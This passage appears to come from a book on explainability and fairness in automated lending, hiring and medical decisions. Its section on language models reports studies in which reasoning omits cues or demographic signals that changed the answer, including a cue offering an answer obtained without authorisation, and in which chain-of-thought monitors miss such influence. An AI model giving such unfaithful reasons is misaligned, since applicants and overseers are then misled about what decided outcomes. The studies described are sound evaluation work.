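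### A proxy in numbers

Ana's lender doesn't ask applicants about their ethnicity. Suppose the applicants belong to two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B, with the following averages.

| | Group A | Group B | Effect on the gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | 33% | 29% | 12 points |
| Neighbourhood default rate | 8% | 4% | 16 points |
| Score, leaving out the joint penalty | 591 | 619 | 28 points |

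The neighbourhood term alone puts group A 16 points behind group B. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, the lender approves 41% of group A and 68% of group B. Lenders often divide the lower rate by the higher one to get the adverse impact ratio, which is 0.60 here. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The attribution for group membership is still zero, because the formula does not use it.

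The lender could delete the neighbourhood field and retrain. Suppose the formula came from fitting a straight-line model to past loans, and that across all applicants the neighbourhood rate rises by 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of debt ratio. Without the field, the debt ratio partly stands in for it, and its weight grows from 3 to 3 + (4 × 0.8) = 6.2. The four-point difference in debt now puts group A 24.8 points behind. The remaining features all look legitimate, but the gap has narrowed by only 3.2 points, even though the deleted field accounted for 16.

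The lender would do better to train the model with the field and then enter 5% for every applicant. The debt ratio would keep its weight of 3 and the gap would fall to 12 points, but the model would lose some accuracy.

Whether the neighbourhood rate is an unfair proxy depends on why it predicts default. If a large local employer is closing, Ana herself may be more likely to lose her job. If the default rate is high because lenders spent years offering group A worse terms, using it lets that past treatment affect new decisions. The formula, the attributions and the approval rates could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the causes.

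A real lender, Earnest Operations, used a similar field. Until September 2017, its score for refinancing student loans included the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The office alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points because of this variable, and that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million. When it announced the settlement, the office said the company would stop using the variable.

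Earnest's staff chose the model's variables and weights themselves, so they could have examined it. Applicants had less chance of noticing the problem. The office alleges that the list of reasons available for refusal letters omitted some educational variables at various times, and that employees chose another reason when the real one was missing.

### What attributions miss

Whether an explanation assigns zero to group membership also depends on the method. Suppose everyone in group A lives in neighbourhoods where the default rate is exactly 8%, and everyone in group B lives in neighbourhoods where it is exactly 4%. An analyst adds group membership to the features to explain, although the formula does not use it. The neighbourhood term lowers a group A member's score by 8 points compared with the average applicant.

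Baseline Shapley attributes all 8 points of the loss to the neighbourhood rate and none to ethnicity. The conditional form of SHAP instead estimates missing features from the known ones. Ethnicity and the neighbourhood rate can each be inferred from the other, so whichever comes first gets the whole loss, and averaging over the two orders gives −4 for each. An auditor therefore can't treat the −4 as proof that the lender uses ethnicity, nor can the lender treat the zero as proof that its scores have nothing to do with ethnicity.

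Attributions also don't show whether a model was trained to predict the right thing. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a widely used algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed, because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. A faithful account of how the algorithm predicted costs would not have exposed the error; that required comparing its predictions with how ill the patients were.

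Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no after-the-fact method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Their proof sketch describes a model that behaves fairly on the inputs an auditor's tool sends it and unfairly on real applicants. This works only if the two kinds of input differ, so an auditor is much harder to fool if they rerun a random sample of past applications and compare the results with the recorded decisions.

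### Race in medical images

A lender can delete a data field that records race, but in a medical image, information about a patient's race may be spread across the whole picture. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from scans, which doctors cannot do. The preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), reports high performance on chest X-rays from three large collections, as well as on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of limbs and necks. The researchers also recovered race from a network trained to recognise individual patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90.

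How the networks do this is only partly clear. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work that identified race from only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, without any shapes. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and concludes that the cues are largely non-biological, such as differences in how staff took the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution. Their race predictions seemed to come from known confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

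A network that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that training on the disease added little or nothing to the racial encoding. A foundation model showed larger differences between groups.

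*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUROC for any of them. But the false-positive rate, the share of patients without a finding whom the model flags anyway, differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other.

These differences arise when the same cut-off applies to everyone. If every member of group A loses 16 points on the lender's score, the order within the group and its AUROC stay the same, but more of its reliable borrowers fall below the cut-off of 600.

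Balancing the races in the pretraining data did not help. The median difference in false-positive rates was 9.6 percentage points with balanced data and 8.9 with the natural mix. It was still 9.3 when the part of the network that processes the image had random weights. A heatmap of one X-ray could not reveal this kind of problem, so a hospital has to compare error rates by group at the cut-off it uses.

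### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. Suppose two lending models each wrongly refuse 20 good borrowers and make no other errors. The first refuses 15 from group A and 5 from group B, and the second refuses 10 from each. The models are equally accurate, so a lender that chooses the first needs a reason other than accuracy.

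*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives are common. Finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but with some effort a company can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than its first attempt. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites the related argument that the company, rather than the person suing it, should have to search for alternatives. That seems right, because only the company can retrain the model.

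Whether the second lending model qualifies as an alternative depends on the definition. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The second model fails this test because it makes five more mistakes about group B, but it passes if only overall accuracy counts.

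In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much models vary when developers simply retrain them. They tested three common types of model on three public datasets covering income, employment and mortgages. The spread between the highest and lowest disparity in selection rates was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

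Critics object that a company could go on searching forever. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule, under which the company may stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

Here c is the cost of training another model and b is the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. Suppose training costs $100 and the lender values each point at $10,000, so the threshold is 0.01 points. After 60 models, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap than all of them is 1 in 61. If such an improvement averages half a point, the expected gain is about 0.008 points, which is below the threshold, so the lender can stop.

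A real lender doesn't know these averages, so the published method calculates a cautious upper limit from the models trained so far. In most of the tests, it trained tens of models more than necessary. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a per cent.

Each model used only about 3,000 cases. Lenders with much larger datasets would probably see less variation and gain less from retraining. The rule also doesn't show what a different set of features or a different target could achieve.

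Most of the lending specialists that Black and colleagues asked about this search used a cruder method called drop-one analysis, in which they remove one feature, retrain the model and check the disparity. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. At others, the modelling team rejects any alternative that performs even slightly worse. One interviewee asked why a firm that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Such firms would have trouble justifying the refusal, since they already tolerate losses of that size.

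### Whether explanations serve every group equally

Explanations can be worse for some groups of people than for others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who relies on explanations that are less faithful for one group of patients and so makes systematically worse decisions about them. The paper proposes checking for this by scoring the quality of each person's explanation, averaging the scores by group and testing whether the difference is statistically significant.

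Unequal faithfulness can also hide discrimination. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proves the following for a simpler model trained to imitate an opaque one:

gap shown by the imitation − gap in the original = average error for group 1 − average error for group 0

The gap is group 1's approval rate minus group 0's, and the error is the imitation's output minus the original's. Suppose the original approves 45% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, a gap of −15 points. If the imitation's error averages zero for group 0 and +10 points for group 1, it approves 55% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. An auditor who studies the imitation then sees a gap of −5 points, a third of the real one.

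*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures of such differences. The first is the largest deviation of any group's fidelity from the average, and the second is the average difference in fidelity between groups. If an imitation agrees with the original for 90% of one group and 80% of another, the average is 85%, so the first measure is 5 percentage points and the second is 10.

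The 2026 framework by Popoola and Sheppard tries to unite such measures under one definition. Explanations are fair if, among people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task, their distribution is the same in each protected group. Two of the measures it covers need a quality score for each explanation:

- ΔREF is the difference between groups in the share of explanations whose quality reaches a set threshold.
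- ΔVEF is the difference between groups in average quality.

If every explanation scores 0.79 in one group and 0.81 in the other, ΔVEF, the difference in average score, is only 0.02. But with a threshold of 0.80, every explanation in the second group passes and none in the first does, so ΔREF, the difference in the share that pass, is 1, the largest possible value. An auditor should therefore report both measures.

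Popoola and Sheppard also set out five requirements. Similar people should get similar explanations whatever their group, and changing only someone's group should not change the explanation. The overall distribution of explanations should be similar across groups, and so should the difficulty of acting on them. Finally, each group should be equally able to understand, contest and use its explanations, though no existing measure captures this.

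The definition excludes proxies from the relevant features, so someone must decide whether the neighbourhood rate is a proxy before applying it. The requirement of similar distributions can also conflict with faithfulness. Group A's refusals depend more on neighbourhood than group B's, and a lender that evened out the explanations would conceal this.

It is easier to measure how much an applicant must change to act on an explanation. An applicant from a neighbourhood with an 8% default rate needs 16 more points than an otherwise identical applicant from one with a 4% rate. To make up the difference, she must earn 8 thousand more or have a debt ratio 5.3 percentage points lower.

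Ezzeddine and colleagues built a system to find sets of up to five recommended changes that work about equally well for two groups. They first trained the underlying models to be reasonably fair. The table shows the percentage of each group that would get the better outcome by following the recommendations.

| Dataset and groups | Each person picks the best option | One option for everyone | Equal number of options | First and third aims combined |
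|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, by gender | 87 / 83 | 76 / 79 | 61.6 / 61.1 | 85 / 86 |
| Income, by race | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 98.5 | 99 / 100 |
| Criminal-risk score, by gender | 98 / 94 | 98 / 94 | 98 / 92 | 98 / 92 |

When the researchers divided each dataset into three clusters of similar people, the gap between the two groups in how often the advice worked ranged from 0 to 11.1 percentage points. The largest gap was in a cluster of the Alzheimer's data, where the advice worked for 79.4% of one group and 90.5% of the other, even though both groups had the same number of options.

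These results show that a program can balance success rates, but not that people could follow the advice. The program was allowed to change features such as a person's age at their latest arrest and a patient's score on a cognitive test. The size of the changes differed little between groups, but a change of the same size may be much harder for one group to make.

### Whether a fairness audit needs explanations

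An auditor can find unequal outcomes without an explanation of the model, which is the strongest reason not to rely on explanations. Calculating the adverse impact ratio takes only the decisions and each person's group, and a provider cannot improve the ratio with a misleading explanation.

Outcome data can help judge whether a gap between groups is justified. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) applies a profit-based test to a financial technology company. If a lender charges one group more than its risk warrants, loans to that group should be more profitable. At this company, loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. This suggests that the algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men, which few people would have guessed from a list of its features.

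Outcome audits have weaknesses too. Many lenders are reluctant to collect data on race and instead estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* adds that fixed thresholds often raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

A model can also treat groups unequally when their outcomes are equal. Suppose group A earned 8 thousand more than group B on average and had the same debts. The extra income would add 16 points, the neighbourhood term would remove them, and average scores would be equal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a test for this. An auditor computes Shapley values for every applicant and trains a second model to predict each person's group from those values alone. Under this test, the first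 model treats the groups differently if the second model predicts group better than chance.

The test shows that some feature's effect differs between groups, but a person still has to judge whether the lender may use that feature. The second model would also succeed if the groups differed only in income and the lender used income in the same way for everyone, so its success isn't enough to establish discrimination.

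Defenders reply that explanations can show where a gap comes from, while an approval rate cannot. With a neighbourhood rate of 5% as the baseline, the average attribution for the lender's neighbourhood field is −12 in group A and +4 in group B, so anyone looking for the source of the gap would find it quickly. This matters to modelling teams. An engineer told Black and colleagues that these teams may learn only that they must change a model, because the firm won't let them see the disparity analysis. FinRegLab (2023), a research organisation, found that some explanation tools reliably identified the features that mattered for fair-lending analysis, even in complex models.

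Knowing the source doesn't necessarily provide the remedy. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested advice from technology companies on making credit models fairer. Two responses recommended dropping the features that diagnostic tools had linked most strongly to disparities. This didn't significantly improve fairness, and it made the models significantly less accurate. Automated searches did much better, and their improvements held up on new data with a different mix of applicants. One of them trained the model to minimise

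prediction error + λ × disparity between groups

Raising λ gives more weight to equality, so trying several values produces a menu of models.

Many lenders avoid this approach because they fear that using race in training is itself disparate treatment, even when the purpose is to reduce a gap. Another of the searches avoids that risk by trying many combinations of features and settings without using protected characteristics. A separate compliance team then compares the resulting models for accuracy and fairness. Ana's lender could do the same, starting with the neighbourhood field.

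## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be used

A language model that screens applications or drafts assessments can write reasons for its own output, while Ana's lender needs a separate method to get reasons out of its model. For example, an employer can submit a CV and get back a decision with a fluent paragraph about the candidate's limited database experience, which the employer can paste into a rejection letter.

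### What the text is

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so its stated reasons are also output from the process that produced the decision. Reasons written before the decision, known as a chain of thought, become part of the input for the decision and may affect it, but reasons written afterwards cannot. Many recent models write a long chain of thought separately from the answer, and users may see all of it, a summary or nothing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares such reasoning to thinking out loud, but adds that if a system doesn't use a chain of thought to reason, any chain it is made to write plays no role in the system.

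Even reasons that a model gives before its answer may not be the ones that led to it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training rewards reasoning for leading to the right answer, which a model can also reach in other ways. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. Models also learn from human writing, which contains many respectable reasons for rejecting people, so their reasons will usually be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

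### Adding a cue

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to that answer and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the cue. If 30 answers out of 100 switch and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 12 of those, the faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%.

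Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes one version, in which the team changed models' answers by reordering multiple-choice options. The models gave logical-sounding arguments for the new answers without mentioning the reordering.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length, using six cues that could change their answers: an expert's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, a hint about the automatic grader, and an answer obtained without authorisation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer, so a detailed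 explanation was no more reliable than a short one.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate was 79.4% for unauthorised answers, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. An office is most likely to supply the last two kinds of cue by accident, for example through a manager's note in the file.

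These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because his cues were more explicit. Classifying the same responses by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Young also searched the reasoning and the answer text separately for words related to the cue, such as "professor". This measure is cruder, but it shows what someone who receives only the answer would miss.

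| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the cue (AI judge) | Cue words in the reasoning | Cue words in the answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

On average, the 12 models mentioned the cue about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and 28.6% of the time in their answer text. The prompt asked the models only to select an option, so some of the gap may be due to short answers. Still, the two models with the most faithful reasoning in the table almost never mentioned the cue in the answer text, which is the part most likely to end up in a letter.

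### Cues in a case file

In office work, the influence on a model's answer is more likely to come from a document than from a sentence naming the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models received questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. This information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or through a tool that fetched it.

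They counted how often an answer followed the user's leanings while the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions this in 60% of those, the silent share, meaning answers that follow the cue with no mention of it in the reasoning, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers. In all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the leanings came through a tool, and also when the model had to infer them. Fetching the information through a tool raised the silent share by 3 to 21 percentage points. An instruction to state how each source shaped the answer narrowed this difference in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the reasoning became less complete about the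 user's message.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested decisions closer to those discussed here. They asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to rate job applicants and patients from 1 to 10, and added irrelevant details, such as a patient remarking that Mercury was in retrograde. For the details that shifted ratings significantly, they had another AI model check the reasoning for signs of influence. Although the checker was told which detail to look for, it detected the influence in only 46% of the hiring conditions and 42% of the medical ones.

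When the researchers told the models to focus on substance and set aside extraneous context, detection fell to 9% and 5%. Part of the drop came from reasoning that discussed the detail and then dismissed it. In everyday choices such as booking a flight, a similar instruction cut detection from 16% to 5% but barely reduced how often the detail changed the choice. An employer that adds such an instruction may therefore get explanations that show less sign of irrelevant details, even though those details still affect the decisions almost as often.

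Some influences on a model's answer involve no cue. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' own values affected their numerical estimates. Claude models' reasoning falsely described the estimates as unbiased, while Qwen models' reasoning explained the bias.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for this gap in hiring. They made versions of real information technology CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name. Models then screened the CVs and decided whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed account of fair hiring.

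With a simple prompt, these instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. For example, the racial gap in the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's company description had little effect.

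Asking for reasons changed the decisions, but not dependably. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered only yes or no about jobs at Meta, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, and returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took Claude Sonnet 4's place in that last test, because the newer model rejected almost everybody.)

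Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the written reasons, even in the conditions where the decisions were biased. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning on, in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing only the demographic signal reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and the reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

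In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications with identical finances that differed in one sentence about religion. The model rejected one because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other because the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation seems sensible on its own, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

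Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence from inside four open-weight models. For race and for gender, they averaged each model's activations over texts about each of the two groups and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then gave every input the same value along that direction, as in the earlier repair for X-ray markers, but set it halfway between the two groups' averages. For example, if White-sounding names average 4 along the direction and Black-sounding names average 2, every CV gets a 3.

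The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model, and average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. The repair also worked when the researchers replaced the names on the CVs with membership of a college alumni group, from which the models had inferred race.

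The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. An employer that rents a commercial model normally can't edit its activations. The repair also doesn't make the written reasons faithful, since it removes two known influences and the reasons still don't mention the others.

### When stated reasons are good evidence

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A mention of ethnicity in the reasoning gives an auditor something to investigate. Arcuschin and colleagues found mentions of one race-related concept in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's reasoning often includes the claim that the applicant's background is irrelevant, and an auditor would still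 have to test that claim.

A model's stated reasons are better evidence when it cannot do the task without writing out the steps. Duzan and Stickland hid a fact about an airline in a chain of clues: a licence holder, its contractor, and the contractor's fine for withholding overtime pay. A model had to connect the clues to act on the fact, and detection rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to reason in writing once chains reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not have to until 15. More capable models may therefore have to write down less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information, and calls for audits that go beyond reading that reasoning.

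A model can screen a CV without a chain of reasoning. The candidate's name can influence the decision immediately, and the model can then generate an acceptable-sounding reason based on the work history.

Defenders of written reasoning also object to the cue test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. Any short account leaves something out, and an omission is different from a false statement. *CoreThink* (2025) summarises the opposing argument by Barez and colleagues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable interpretability and can mislead people in law and healthcare.

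The defence is reasonable for a developer looking for faults, who can use an incomplete record. It fails when a person is owed reasons, because American lenders may not leave out a principal reason and European controllers must explain the procedure they actually applied. In each of the 63 reversed decisions, the omitted factor decided the outcome. For most other applicants, the name probably made no difference and the stated reasons may have been accurate, but nobody can tell from a letter whether the name mattered. An organisation should keep the reasoning on file for auditors and send it out as the explanation only after testing it.

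### Swap details and compare

A deployer can test what affects a model's decisions by changing one detail of the input at a time, without trusting anything the model writes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name.

Only pairs with different decisions are informative. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, the White-sounding name alone got a callback in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name alone in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a difference:

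χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An employer that tested only 240 pairs might see counts of about 10 and 4, which give a statistic of 1.8, and would wrongly conclude that the model had passed. Testing thousands of pairs is practical when software generates them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) generates the CVs automatically because building them by hand is too expensive to repeat every time a model is retrained.

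Results for one model don't carry over to another. Every later model that Gao and colleagues tested either showed no significant racial gap, as with GPT-5.4-mini, or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. But their prompts were short and asked for a one-word answer, and company details brought back bias in the earlier experiment, so an employer should run the swaps with its own prompt and job descriptions.

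It should also swap more than names. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 sample inputs and propose details that might affect the decision, then tested each detail on hundreds or thousands of pairs. They found that two Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, usually without citing the tone. Few lenders would have thought to test for tone. The method can miss details that the language model doesn't propose, and an edit may change more than intended, so a person should read a sample of the pairs.

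A model that treats groups equally may still choose badly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) start with a CV that meets a job's requirements and remove some of the qualifications, so that one version is clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better CV in 96% of pairs, but many models did so in less than 95%. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of declining to choose.

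The same technique can test a draft rejection letter. If the letter gives a lack of database experience as a reason, the employer can add that experience to the CV and run the model on it several times. If the model still rejects the candidate, the lack of experience didn't decide the case alone. Another shortcoming may also have been sufficient for rejection, so the employer should try correcting all the stated shortcomings together. If the decision still doesn't change, the letter has left something out.

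### Let the model read and a rule decide

The safer design uses the language model to extract facts from documents, such as dates of employment or monthly debt payments, and to quote the passage that supports each one, but leaves the decision to a readable rule. Young describes a related method from Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer. Because the program produces the answer, its steps accurately show how the answer was computed, though the translation can still be wrong.

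Suppose Ana's lender uses a language model to read her bank statements, and the model records yearly debt payments of 12,880 instead of 10,880. Her debt ratio becomes almost 38% instead of 32%, and the formula gives her about 556 points instead of 574. If the lender shows her the extracted figures, she can spot the mistake and have it corrected. An explanation saying only that her debts were high for her income would have sounded right with either figure.

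The extracted fields must be factual. If a rule awards points for "strong leadership", the score still depends on the language model's judgement. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested CVs that differed only in the applicant's name and found differences in how the models' summaries framed the candidates. An employer should ask for fields that a person can check against the document, such as the number of people managed, and also test whether changing the name changes those fields.

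The rule can still contain a proxy, such as the neighbourhood rate in the lender's rule, and it leaves out any information that has no field. For example, it may count a two-year gap in employment against an applicant whose cover letter explains the gap. The employer can add a field for documented reasons, such as illness or caring for a relative, or have a person read such letters.

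## Whether explanations help people review and contest decisions

A faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers have run many experiments on reviewers, such as loan officers and doctors, who must decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. Court cases are more informative about people who contest decisions.

### Clinicians with a biased model

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely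 in patients aged 80 or over.

Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%, and the table shows how it changed.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
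|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered roughly two points, but this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps may help somewhat. Clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than they would have with no AI.

### Readable models can hide mistakes too

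In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight features.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model's predictions for ordinary apartments more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

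To test error detection, researchers showed people an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the odd layout, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A repeat of the experiment with prices closer to the American median gave the same result.

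The participants were laypeople and the clearest result depends on one apartment, so trained loan officers might do better. The finding doesn't contradict the asthma case described earlier, because those researchers studied a model's rules before anyone used it, whereas a reviewer has to notice what is unusual about one case among many.

### What an explanation adds to the advice

People often decide better with AI advice than without it, so a fair test of explanations compares advice plus an explanation with advice alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) made this comparison with about 100 people in each condition. On beer reviews, people working alone judged 82% correctly and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%. Explanations, even ones written by an expert, also brought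 no significant improvement on book reviews or law-school admission questions.

On the beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that averaging hid. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes.

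The average benefit is also small in newer evidence. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants in total. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only a little, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still.

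Results in medicine are mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

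In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that such experiments underestimate what people can do. They re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session and never learned the right answers. When participants got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero.

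Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Feedback also doesn't make explanations useful in every task. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, participants learned after each case whether they had been right, but explanations still had no measurable benefit beyond that of the confidence score.

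### Over-reliance

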